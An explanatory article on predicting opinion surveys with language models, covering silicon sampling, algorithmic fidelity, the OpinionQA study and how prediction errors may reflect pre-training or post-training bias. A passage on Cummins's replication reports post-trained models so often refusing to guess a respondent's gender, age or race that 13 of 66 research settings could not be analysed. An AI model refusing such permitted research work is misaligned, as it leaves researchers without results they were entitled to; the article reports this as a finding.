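# Predicting survey opinions with zero-shot prompts: what the errors show about bias from pre-training

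## How a model is asked to predict a survey, and why its errors might show pre-training bias

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Since 2022, social scientists and computer scientists have used such models to predict how people answer opinion surveys. They give the model a survey question and compare its answers with those a polling organisation collected from real people. Some hope to make polling cheaper or to fill gaps in old surveys. Others are more interested in the model, because its errors might show whose opinions are most common in the text it learned from. In *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, Simmons and Hare (2023) reviewed the early attempts and found that most concerned groups in the United States.

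### Training and prompting

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. The model starts with random internal settings, and a training program feeds it a very large body of text, mostly from public websites, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model predicts each next token, and the program adjusts the settings to make the actual next token more probable. A model that has had only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a survey question with an answer or with another survey question, since web pages contain both.

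Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example instructions with suitable responses, and then on ratings of its own responses by people or another program. This takes far less data and computing than pre-training. It also means that the model learns from the people who wrote the example responses and rated its own, in addition to those who wrote the web pages used in pre-training.

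A user steers the finished model with a prompt, the text that the model continues or responds to. Many prompts include a few solved examples of the task, but a zero-shot prompt includes none. The model is given no one's answer to the survey question and is not trained on the survey. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), a study of vote prediction, calls this approach "zero-shot opinion prediction" and describes it as the usual one in earlier work, typically with OpenAI's models.

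### Two ways of asking, two ways of reading the answer

Take an invented question with four possible answers:

> Should your city make its buses free to ride?
> A. Definitely yes
> B. Probably yes
> C. Probably no
> D. Definitely no

A researcher can give the model only the text of a survey question, without saying who is answering. The model's answers are then its default opinion, a term that does not imply that the model holds views. The model's representativeness is how closely its default opinion matches the answers of the public, or of one group within it.

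The alternative is a persona prompt, which describes the respondent before asking the question, for example as a 68-year-old white woman in Ohio who finished high school and usually votes Republican. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, call this the dominant approach to predicting survey opinions and credit it to the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues. The wording varies a good deal. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tried three versions, which gave the trait as the answer to an earlier multiple-choice question, stated it in a free-text biography, or told the model to pretend to be a member of the group. A model's steerability is how closely it matches a group after such a prompt. If a researcher writes a persona prompt from the traits of each of a thousand real survey respondents, the model's answers form a silicon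 sample.

The researcher must then turn the model's output into percentages. The obvious method is to run the prompt perhaps a hundred times and count how often the model gives each answer. Replies differ between runs because the program draws each token at random, weighted by its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If the program always takes the most likely token, a hundred runs tend to give the same reply, and a slight preference for one answer looks like unanimity. In a silicon sample, much of the variety comes from differences between the personas.

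The other method reads the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without having the model write an answer. Suppose that after the bus question the model gives a probability of 0.24 to "A", 0.32 to "B", 0.16 to "C" and 0.08 to "D", with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other continuations. The four letters total 0.80. Dividing each by that total gives 30%, 40%, 20% and 10%, which is the model's opinion distribution for the question, with 70% for free buses and 30% against. Santurkar and colleagues used this method, leaving out the option to refuse, and then measured the distance between the model's distribution and the human one.

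Reading the 70% as the share of the public that would say yes requires a further assumption. The figure is the probability the model assigns to a token, and it could equally reflect uncertainty about what a single respondent would say. Training does not force this probability to match the share of survey respondents who say yes.

### The surveys that serve as yardsticks

Three American surveys supply most of the human answers. The oldest is the American National Election Studies (ANES), begun in 1948. Its interviewers question people before and after presidential elections about the parties, the candidates, the issues and their own vote, according to the social science data archive ICPSR's catalogue entry, *American National Election Study (ANES) Series*. Investigators at Michigan, Stanford, Duke and the University of Texas at Austin lead the project, and the National Science Foundation helps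 fund it, according to the University of Michigan's *The American National Election Studies (ANES)*.

The General Social Survey (GSS) covers a wider range of subjects. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run it since 1972, almost every year at first and in even-numbered years since 1994. NORC's *About the GSS* lists civil liberties, crime, morality and national spending among its subjects. Interviews average 90 minutes and have historically been mostly face to face. A core of questions returns in each round, which lets researchers follow an opinion over decades, but NORC notes that space for questions is limited and many appear only once.

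Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is a group of roughly 10,000 adults who take surveys repeatedly. People can't volunteer for it. Since 2018, Pew has randomly selected households from the Postal Service's list of residential addresses and invited one adult from each (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel*). Pew sends out one or two surveys each month, often to about half the panel, and weights the answers so that groups who respond less often are represented in proportion to their share of the population.

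The surveys used to judge a model's predictions have errors of their own. In the panel's survey of late August 2026, 5,166 of the 5,602 people sampled took part, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives a margin of sampling error of 1.6 percentage points. The response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. The margin is also wider for subgroups. By the textbook formula, it is more than four points either way for a group of 500 respondents, so a prediction that differs from the survey by three points may still match the group's actual opinion. The 2020 ANES overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump, and a study in the ICPSR collection found that the two candidates' supporters differed enough in their willingness to respond to explain the error. A model that predicted a few points more support for Trump than that survey found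 could have been closer to the actual vote.

### Why an error might point to the training text

Errors in predicting surveys might show pre-training bias because a zero-shot prompt gives the model no sample answers to copy. Its answer to the bus question must come from associations formed in training, between words about buses, fares and taxes and words of approval or complaint, and between those and the words that describe a 68-year-old Republican in Ohio. If young city dwellers wrote a disproportionate share of the training text, the associations should lean towards what young city dwellers write. A single error proves little, but if the model errs towards the views of the same kind of person on question after question, it is reasonable to suspect that much of the text was written by or about that kind of person.

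Santurkar and colleagues offered a cautious version of this inference. The base models they tested came from two companies but most closely matched much the same American groups. They suggested this might be because all the models had learned from snapshots of the internet and so "mimic similar pools of human writers". This explanation is a conjecture, since they compared the models' answers with people's answers and did not examine the training text.

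A model may also have seen a survey's results during pre-training, since polling results are public and newspapers repeat them. This makes correct predictions as hard to interpret as wrong ones, because a good prediction could be recall, which would not show whose opinions the rest of the training text contains. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a study of models built to imitate particular individuals, raises this concern about the surveys and experiments behind the more encouraging results. Zero-shot prompting leaves example answers out of the prompt, but they may still be in the training text.

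### Four places an error can come from

The probe looks for errors caused by skewed pre-training text, and there is direct evidence that this text is skewed. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, drew large random samples from the training sets of three open models and had other language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about one pre-training document in twenty had a political leaning, but every set had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. They then asked the models about 239 policy statements from European voting guides and compared the answers on eight policy issues with the balance of support and opposition in the documents. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and most of the base models already showed it before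 post-training.

That association is strong, but each correlation rests on eight points. The pre-training sets are also very similar (their average correlation is 0.96), so a model's answers would probably correlate with another model's training text nearly as well as with its own. Ceron and colleagues stress that they have not shown cause. The two-to-one ratio measures a departure from an even split between left and right, not from American public opinion. A skew also need not be political. Kim and Lee point to stereotypes, because much of the training text about a group may come from outside it, and the model may then amplify the stereotypes in that text.

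A persona prompt might correct some of this bias. If the training text contains enough writing by or about older Republicans in Ohio, a silicon sample can give them their proper weight even when few of them wrote it. This fails when the writing about a group is inaccurate or scarce.

Post-training can also produce this kind of error. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, compared 18 models' answers with human answers to 406 questions from the ANES, the GSS and two international datasets. The models leaned towards the kinder or more socially approved answer. The average shift was small, but all 18 leaned that way on questions where people like to present themselves well, and 17 did on questions about avoiding harm. To find which stage of training was responsible, the team compared base and post-trained versions of Alibaba's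 Qwen2.5 models at five sizes. Post-training increased the lean at four of them. Three of the models did not fall below the human average on those two kinds of question even when given personas rewritten to be selfish and tolerant of harm, so the range of people that a post-trained model can imitate seems to have narrowed as well.

These two results are compatible. In the one model family that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage of training, the base model already leaned the same way politically as the later versions. The post-training documents were more lopsided than anything in pre-training, with 4.5 and 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Post-training may therefore enlarge a lean that began in pre-training and add other biases, such as the preference for approved answers.

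Comparing a base model with its post-trained version could separate the effects of pre-training and post-training, but base models are hard to survey. They do not reliably follow instructions, and their answers stray from the question. Pythia, the oldest model in the study by Ceron and colleagues, gave so many invalid answers that the correlation with its training text (0.66) was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

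The prompt can also cause errors that are not evidence about who wrote the training text. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models and found that they tended to choose whichever answer was labelled A. When the order of the answers was shuffled, the responses moved towards an even spread over all the options. In the bus question A means "definitely yes", so a model with this habit would seem to favour free buses, and would seem to oppose them if the order were reversed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement, whereas people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer puts to them. Li and colleagues found that models leaned towards kind answers most when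 they answered as themselves, less when they played a persona, and least when they predicted what that person would choose.

Finally, the persona may lack a trait that matters to the prediction. Kim and Lee give the example of same-sex marriage. Sexual orientation is crucial to predicting a respondent's view, but the GSS began asking about it only after 2008. For earlier respondents, a researcher can supply age, race, education and party, but the model will give the same prediction for a gay man and a straight man who share all four. The silicon sample will therefore miss the difference between their views, even if the model has learned everything correctly.

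More detailed descriptions of people improve predictions, up to a point. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* cites a project that gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and then predicted further answers with 72% accuracy. That was 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again, which implies that they changed their answers nearly one time in five. Some of the model's apparent errors about individuals are therefore due to people answering inconsistently.

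### Errors that cancel

A model can match a survey's overall result exactly and still be badly wrong about groups within the population. Aggregate accuracy is how close the model's overall result is to the survey's, and subgroup accuracy is the same comparison for one group.

In a hypothetical survey of two equal-sized groups, 80% of the first group and 30% of the second support a policy, so overall support is 55%. Two models predict these results, and a third column of predictions gives everyone the survey's average.

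| | Survey | Model X | Model Y | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 95% | 65% | 55% |
| Second group | 30% | 15% | 45% | 55% |
| Whole population | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Error in each group | – | 15 points | 15 points | 25 points |
| Gap between groups | 50 points | 80 points | 20 points | 0 points |

The aggregate error is the sum of the subgroup errors, each multiplied by the group's share of the population. For Model X that is 0.5 × (+15) + 0.5 × (−15) = 0. For Model Y the signs are reversed, so the sum is also zero. Both models match the population total, but X's predictions describe a country far more divided than the real one, and Y's describe a country that nearly agrees. The average size of the subgroup errors is 15 points for both models, so only the signed errors or the predicted gap between the groups can distinguish them.

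The errors cancel exactly only when the two groups are the same size, but they can nearly cancel when the sizes differ. If the first group makes up 60% of the population, true support is 60%, while Model X predicts 63% and Model Y predicts 57%. Both models are still off by 15 points in each group, but their overall error of three points is about what a pollster would accept.

Both failures occur in practice. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, report that Pew's synthetic respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, used persona prompts with three leading models and ten surveys from the United States and Canada, and found exaggeration on some topics and compression on others. The models' answers for particular groups were also less accurate than using the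 survey's average for every group. In the invented example both models beat that benchmark easily, because the groups are 50 points apart. But if two groups stand at 57% and 53%, the average is only two points off for each, and a model that moves each group a few points too far toward its stereotype does worse than one that ignores the groups.

The direction of a subgroup error is weak evidence about its source. Model X's pattern could come from pre-training text written mostly by the most outspoken members of each group. It could also come from post-training that concentrates probability on each group's most common answer, which would push 80% up and 30% down. We would expect Model Y's pattern if the personas lacked the trait that divides the groups, but a tendency to spread answers evenly over the options would produce much the same pattern.

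## GPT-3 and the votes of ANES respondents, 2012 to 2020

Argyle, Busby, Fulda and colleagues (2022) created the first silicon samples, which imitated American voters, in *Out of One, Many*. They used the traits of thousands of real ANES respondents to describe each person to GPT-3, then used the model to predict that person's vote in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. *Political Analysis* published the paper online in February 2023, and most later work on silicon samples either copies its procedure or criticises it.

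GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model, so none of its errors can come from post-training. This makes the study more useful than most for questions about pre-training.

### Algorithmic fidelity

Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 has many biases, each tied to a kind of person, whereas researchers often treat bias as a single property of a whole model, such as sexism or a left lean. Different people wrote different parts of the training text, and the model learned connections between who they were and what they wrote, which Argyle and colleagues describe as "many various patterns of association between ideas, attitudes, and contexts". A prompt that describes a rural evangelical should draw out different associations from one that describes a young Black Democrat. On this view, the model's overall lean is only an average, and a suitable prompt can replace it with the lean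 of one group.

The name they gave this property is algorithmic fidelity. It is the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output match those found within human groups. They proposed four criteria for it:

1. Readers cannot tell the model's responses from comparable human ones (the "social science Turing test").
2. Readers can work out from a response the main traits of the person described in the prompt ("backward continuity").
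3. The response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
4. The responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data do ("pattern correspondence").

A model could meet the second criterion by producing stereotypes, since stereotyped answers are the easiest to trace back to a group. The fourth is harder to meet that way because it concerns the strength as well as the direction of the relationship between traits and opinions. None of the four requires the model to get the population total right, so Argyle and colleagues needed a further step for that.

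### Correcting the mix of speakers

Suppose a researcher asks a base model thousands of times to complete a sentence about voting, with no description of the speaker. Each completion continues the text as if some kind of person were writing it. Call that person's background B, for backstory, and the vote V. The share of completions that favour one candidate is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over every kind of backstory. P(B) is how often the model continues as a person of that kind, and P(V | B) is how likely such a person is to vote for the candidate, according to the model.

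GPT-3's distribution of backstories, P(B), is wrong for almost any purpose because it reflects who writes on the internet and whose writing the developers collected, and neither group is a random sample of Americans. Argyle and colleagues therefore replaced it with backstories from ANES respondents, so that each kind of person appeared as often as in the survey. They used the model only for P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a backstory. This approach, called silicon sampling, resembles the weighting that pollsters apply.

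Suppose half of a country's voters rent their homes and half own them, but renters wrote 80% of a model's training text. The model correctly estimates that 30% of renters and 60% of owners vote Republican. Weighting these estimates by each group's share of the training text gives a Republican share of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. Weighting them by each group's share of voters gives the correct 45%. But if the model's estimate for owners is a caricature, at 70%, weighting by share of voters gives 50%, because reweighting doesn't correct errors in the estimates themselves.

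The method assumes that the model's P(V | B) is close to the human one for every kind of person in the sample. This is demanding because the model must have learned enough about small groups as well as large ones, and the backstory must include the traits that affect the answer. The prediction will be inaccurate if survey respondents differ from people with the same backstory in the training text, for instance because only the angriest people with that backstory write about politics.

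The formula separates two kinds of error from pre-training. Silicon sampling removes errors in P(B), such as too many renters in the training text, but not errors in P(V | B), such as a false picture of how homeowners vote. An accurate silicon sample is therefore no evidence that the training text represents the public. The sample can be accurate even when the people who wrote the text are very unrepresentative, as long as each group's part of the text is a fair guide to that group.

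### Predicting the vote

The backstories for the vote study used up to ten ANES answers: race or ethnicity, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the respondent discussed politics with family and friends, feelings about the American flag, and state of residence. Argyle and colleagues turned these into short first-person sentences and ended with an unfinished one, such as "In 2016, I voted for", a format that suits a base model.

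They took the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names as the next word and rescaled them to add up to 1. For the aggregate result, they averaged the Republican probability over all respondents. To compare the model with individuals, they counted anyone with a Republican probability above 0.50 as a predicted Republican voter.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
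| Republican share, ANES respondents | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share of the actual two-party vote | 48.0% | 48.9% | 47.7% |
| Agreement with the respondent's own vote: strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement with the respondent's own vote: pure independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3 underestimated the Republican's share of the vote in the survey by 1.3 points in 2012 and 4.5 points in 2016, then overestimated it by 6 points in 2020. The errors changed sign, though they should all have had the same sign if the training text had given the model a steady tilt towards Democrats within each kind of backstory. Three elections are only weak evidence, but they don't support the idea that a partisan tilt from pre-training dominated the predictions once the mix of speakers was right.

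The actual vote complicates the 2020 result. GPT-3's prediction was half a point from Trump's real share, while the survey was more than six points away. Since the two candidates' supporters differed in their willingness to answer that year's ANES, a model with a true picture of the electorate could well predict too many Trump votes for the people who did respond. Part of the six-point "error" may be of this kind. It would be wrong to credit GPT-3 with forecasting the election, though, since the backstories came from the same unrepresentative respondents. In 2012 the identical procedure put Mitt Romney nine points below his actual share, because the sample itself was short of Romney voters. (The ANES deliberately interviewed extra Black and Hispanic respondents that year, which probably explains much of the gap.)

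GPT-3's 2020 predictions could not have come from recalling that year's results, because its training text ended in 2019. Across all respondents, its predictions matched the person's reported vote in roughly 85 to 90% of cases in each of the three years, and accuracy was no lower in 2020 than in the other two. The model could have learned beforehand that people who call themselves Republicans vote for Republicans, and that Trump was the likely nominee.

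At this level of overall agreement, the model still assigned at least one voter in ten to the wrong candidate. In 2012 its predicted vote share was off by little more than a percentage point, so its errors in the two directions must have nearly cancelled out.

With the cut at 0.50, a group in which everyone has a 0.55 probability of voting for the same candidate would come out as unanimous. Averaging the probabilities, as Argyle and colleagues did for the totals, avoids this. Asking a model to pick one candidate per person has the same problem, and the result can be extreme. Li and Yao (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1*, had a later OpenAI model choose a candidate in the 2024 election for personas that other researchers had built from census distributions. Using only race, age, sex and state, it predicted the winner in eight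 of nine states. But it gave Kamala Harris 98.2% of the vote in California, where she won 58.7%, and gave Trump no votes there.

### Why 97% can be a weak result

GPT-3's predictions matched the votes reported by Black respondents between 94% and 97% of the time, about as often as for strong partisans. Black Americans voted overwhelmingly for the Democrat in all three elections, so anyone who knew only this could have predicted their votes about as well.

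A model with some ability to tell voters apart can still score lower than a rule that predicts the same vote for everybody. If 95 of 100 voters chose the Democrat and five chose the Republican, a rule that always predicts "Democrat" is right 95% of the time but identifies no Republicans. A model that predicts five Republicans and is right about two of them misses three Republicans and mislabels three Democrats, so its agreement is 94%.

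Cohen's kappa is a statistic designed for this problem. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected if the predictions had the same totals but were handed out at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so the model's kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.37. The blanket rule has a kappa of 0, and perfect predictions would have a kappa of 1. For Black respondents, an appendix to the paper gives kappas of 0.31 in 2012, 0.51 in 2016 and 0.49 in 2020. So GPT-3 did distinguish some Black Republicans from Black Democrats, but much less well than one would expect from the 97% figure.

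This matters for bias because a stereotype misrepresents the people who differ from their group's majority. In the 2024 test, Li and Yao found that GPT-4.1 predicted a vote for Harris from every Black persona, when the real figure was 83%, so it missed the other 17%. Those personas didn't include party, which left the model little information to distinguish one Black voter from another. ANES backstories provide more.

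### How much of the work party identification does

GPT-3 predicted the votes of strong partisans more accurately than those of pure independents, which suggests that most of its accuracy came from the party identification in the backstory. A respondent whose backstory includes "strong Republican" is very likely to have voted Republican. For respondents who lean towards neither party, the model had to rely on the other traits, and in 2020 its predictions were little better than chance.

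Ordinary statistical models also depend on party identification. In the vote data used for *Learning from Convenience Samples*, most respondents voted for the party they identified with. When the researchers shuffled party identification among respondents, a logistic regression's accuracy fell by about 31 percentage points. Shuffling age, the next most important trait, reduced accuracy by only a quarter as much.

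In their second experiment, Li and Yao tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, on ANES data without giving it respondents' party or ideology. They gave it ten other traits for each of 2,882 respondents to the 2024 survey, including race, education, income, sexual orientation and the race of the respondent's spouse. The model predicted 61.0% of the votes correctly. Predicting Harris for everyone would have scored 53% (1,532 of 2,882), and a logistic regression on the same traits reached 64.8%. The election, the model and the list of traits all differ from those in the GPT-3 study, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, 61% is close to GPT-3's score for independents in 2012 and 2016, and far below its overall score.

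The regression's narrow lead is informative about the cause. If demographic traits alone allow a fitted statistical model to reach only 65%, most of GPT-4.1's errors reflect the limits of the traits and say little about the training text. The part that might be blamed on the model is the gap of about four points. Even there the explanation need not be skewed text. Li and Yao asked the model to name the traits behind each prediction, and it named education, income, race and place of upbringing most often, whereas sexual orientation and gender were among the regression's four strongest predictors. (A model's account of its own reasons may not describe how it reached the answer.)

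Voting is also unusually easy to predict. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, compared how much of the variation in people's answers a linear regression on their traits could explain with how much a prompted language model could. For the presidential vote in the 2012 ANES, a regression on demographics, attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variation. They then tested language models on 21 questions from that survey, using 600 respondents and two levels of persona detail for each question. The models did better on questions where the regression explained more. One of the best models explained about 81% as much variation as the regression, and none surpassed it. Where the traits explained less than a tenth of the variation, the models' predictions often explained none.

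So GPT-3's success at predicting votes does not mean it can predict opinions that cut across party and background. The same pattern appears outside the United States. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested three models on Taiwan's 2024 election study and found 67% accuracy on partisan attitudes but 23% on questions about sovereignty.

### Word lists and a twelve-question interview

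The vote study was the second of three. In the first, Argyle and colleagues used an existing survey in which Americans had listed four words to describe Republicans and four to describe Democrats. They gave GPT-3 backstories of those respondents and had it write its own lists. Then they hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists without telling them which ones GPT-3 had written. The judges thought a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, a difference well within chance. They also guessed the writer's party more often than chance from both kinds of list.

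This meets the first two criteria, but on a task where a model has few chances to produce text that is recognizably machine-written. Four words are too few to contain a muddled argument. The original task also asked people for their image of a party, so a model that had learned the usual partisan insults would do well at it.

The third study was a harder test of pattern correspondence. It used twelve items from the 2016 ANES, which covered demographics, church attendance, patriotism, political interest, ideology, party, turnout and vote. The prompt took the form of an interview that included a respondent's answers to all but one of the items, and GPT-3 supplied the missing answer. Argyle and colleagues repeated this with each item left out in turn.

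They compared the results using Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two sets of categories are related. It is 0 when knowing one answer doesn't help in guessing the other, and 1 when one answer fully determines the other. They calculated V for each pair of items among the human respondents, and again with GPT-3's answer in place of the human one. If party and church attendance are weakly related among people, they should be weakly related in the silicon data too. In a later recalculation, the two sets of values had a correlation of 0.72 and differed by 0.05 on average. That is a close match, but matching the relationships between pairs of answers is a weaker test than matching the results of a regression with several traits at once, which other researchers later tested with ChatGPT.

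### The same data with other settings

That recalculation comes from *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025), in which Cummins tested how much the third study's result depended on choices that another researcher might reasonably have made differently. Cummins repeated the procedure in 66 ways on 500 of the original 2016 respondents. The versions differed in the model (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Llama 3.3), its temperature or reasoning effort, the form of the prompt (interview, narrative profile or bullet points), and whether the prompt gave all the other answers or left out those on party, ideology, vote and patriotism.

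Of the 66 cases, 53 had enough usable answers to analyse. In these, the correlation between human and silicon associations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. GPT-3.5 Turbo produced the highest correlation, at a high temperature with a narrative prompt and full information. Llama 3.3 produced the lowest, at zero temperature with the original interview prompt and reduced information. Some extremes are based on few respondents, but the range was still 0.23 to 0.78 among cases with at least 100 complete respondents.

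Researchers using the same survey could report that silicon samples reproduce American political attitudes or that they fail to, depending on which settings they happened to choose. The results do not point to a safe default, since the ten best settings included all three forms of prompt and half of them used the reduced information.

A model's pre-training is fixed, so if its results change with the prompt or temperature, the change must have another source. An error that disappears under a different prompt is therefore poor evidence about whose opinions the training text contains. The full range of 0.23 to 0.84 somewhat overstates the effect of prompt and temperature, because it also includes differences between models, which were trained differently.

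Thirteen of the 66 settings dropped out because the models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race so often that the analysis was incomplete. GPT-3 could not have had this problem in the same form. These models all had post-training, which commonly teaches a model to avoid such guesses. When Cummins left those three items out, all 66 settings produced results, and the range widened to between 0.01 and 0.86.

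Newer models could match or beat GPT-3, an older base model, on the order of the associations from weakest to strongest, but none matched it on their size. The average gap between human and silicon values of Cramér's V was never below 0.08 in the 53 analysable cases, compared with 0.05 for the original GPT-3 data. Post-training might be responsible, by making the answers more uniform or more stereotyped. The smaller sample might also have made the newer models look worse, since V is noisier and tends to run high when there are few respondents.

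Some of the variation is systematic, however. Cummins split the 500 respondents in two, picked the best setting on one half and tried it on the other. The correlation fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. A researcher with enough human answers can therefore find a setting that works for a particular purpose. The same exercise failed on a separate dataset of 85 people who had answered two psychological questionnaires. The chosen setting matched the human correlation almost exactly in the first half, but gave −0.02 in the second, where the human correlation was 0.36. In that dataset, settings that ranked people more accurately on one of the questionnaires tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between the two.

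### A newer model and a different public

Models have improved a lot since GPT-3, and newer ones may have solved these problems. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that newer ones have since replaced. They compared its answers with those of 2,012 respondents in the Singapore part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and morals. They described each respondent to the model by 14 traits and generated 30 simulated answers per person to eight questions about immigration and 19 about ethics.

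Lam and colleagues also compared two ways of running the survey. In what they call slow sampling, which Argyle and colleagues had used, each prompt contains one question or a small block of questions, and the model starts afresh each time. In fast sampling, a single long prompt contains the whole questionnaire. Researchers have mostly used slow sampling, partly from habit and partly to stop earlier questions from influencing answers to later ones. In this test, fast sampling took 50 hours of computing instead of 335, cost half as much, and was about as accurate.

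Neither was very accurate. The average question was off by about 0.4 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers are spread. The spread was much less accurate. The silicon answers had only about 24% of the human standard deviation, and on eight of the 27 questions all the silicon respondents gave the same answer, run after run. They all agreed that immigration gives people from poor countries a better living and that theft, bribery and benefit fraud are never justifiable. Some real Singaporeans told interviewers they disagreed.

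Most of the errors in GPT-5.4's averages made Singaporeans seem more favourable to immigration than they were, more accepting of homosexuality and divorce, and stricter about cheating and violence. On a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), the model's average for divorce was about 6, while the survey average was 4.1. These errors resemble the lean towards kind or approved answers that Li, Wang and colleagues traced partly to post-training. They would also be expected if the training text came largely from countries with more liberal views on sex and marriage. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations because it did not include a base version of GPT-5.4.

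GPT-5.4 also reproduced the associations between opinions less closely than GPT-3 did. The correlation between human and silicon values of Cramér's V was 0.72 for GPT-3 on the ANES. For GPT-5.4 it was 0.28 for immigration and 0.57 for ethics under slow sampling, and 0.42 and 0.69 under fast sampling. GPT-5.4's personas did not include party, ideology or vote, the questions were moral ones, and Singaporeans probably wrote a far smaller part of its training text than Americans did, so the lower correlations do not show that it is the poorer model.

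Any method that guesses an opinion from a few traits would lose some variation, since people who share those traits still disagree. Ku found that conventional statistical models trained on Taiwanese survey answers also produced too little variation. But predicting the same answer on theft or immigration for 2,012 different people goes beyond that. Lam and colleagues ran the model at a temperature of 1, which draws answers in proportion to their probability, so if it had learned how often people dissent, it would have produced at least a few dissenting answers.

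## Nine models and 1,498 Pew questions: whose default opinions they gave

Santurkar and colleagues measured the default opinions of nine models, meaning the answers they give when the prompt doesn't describe a person, on subjects ranging from gun laws to marriage. They tested both base and post-trained models, so their study provides early evidence on which stage of training causes an error. Argyle and colleagues' study provides little evidence about default opinions because they gave GPT-3 a detailed backstory for every voter.

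### The questions, the groups and the models

The OpinionQA dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, taken between 2017 and 2021. Each poll had a main subject, such as driverless vehicles, trust in science or family life, and had between about 2,500 and 10,200 respondents. The researchers edited the questions as little as possible. They reworded those that referred to an earlier question and dropped those whose wording depended on a respondent's previous answer.

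The researchers sorted the respondents into 60 groups by 12 traits: region, sex, age, education, race, citizenship, marital status, religion, religious attendance, party, income and ideology. Each group is defined by a single trait, so the study has results for Republicans and for Black Americans but none for Black Republicans.

Four of the nine models were base models. Two were OpenAI's ada and davinci, versions of GPT-3 with 350 million and 175 billion parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts. The other two were AI21 Labs' j1-grande and j1-jumbo, with 17 billion and 178 billion parameters. The five post-trained models were AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta and OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The companies disclosed little about training, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may also have had some training on instructions.

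### From answer letters to an alignment score

The companies' software reports each token's probability as a natural logarithm. In one example, the researchers told text-davinci-003 that it was a Democrat and asked how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The logarithms were −0.6 for "a great deal", −0.8 for "a fair amount", −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all". Raising *e* to each of these powers gives 0.55, 0.45 and two numbers around one in a million. Dividing each result by their total gives 55% and 45% for the first two answers and practically nothing for the others, which would mean that almost no Democrats doubted the connection.

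This procedure does not show how much probability the model gave to text other than an answer letter. The letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, and much more in the post-trained models. The software listed only the most probable tokens, 100 for OpenAI's models and 10 for AI21's. When an answer letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had.

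The study compared the model's distribution of answers with the human one using the 1-Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest number of steps, averaged over all answers, that answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away, and a model that always answers "not at all" is three steps away. Measures that ignore the order of the answers would count both models as equally wrong.

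For answers in order, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions. Suppose people and a model answer a four-option question like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Running total, people | 40% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| Running total, model | 10% | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Gap | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |

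The gaps add up to 0.9. Moving 30% of the model's answers three steps, from D to A, gives the same result: 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. The largest possible distance with *N* options is *N* − 1, so the alignment score for one question is

alignment = 1 − distance / (*N* − 1)

which here is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.7. A perfect match scores 1. The score for a set of questions is the average over all of them. Representativeness is this average for a model's default opinions, compared with either the whole public or one group. The researchers left out the option to refuse, which has no place on the scale, and put a final "neither" or "about the same" in the middle.

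The score favors models that spread their answers across the options. In the same example, a model that had no information about public opinion and gave each option 25% would be at a distance of 0.5 and score 0.83. A model that put 100% on A would be at a distance of 1.0 and score 0.67, even though it correctly picked the most popular answer.

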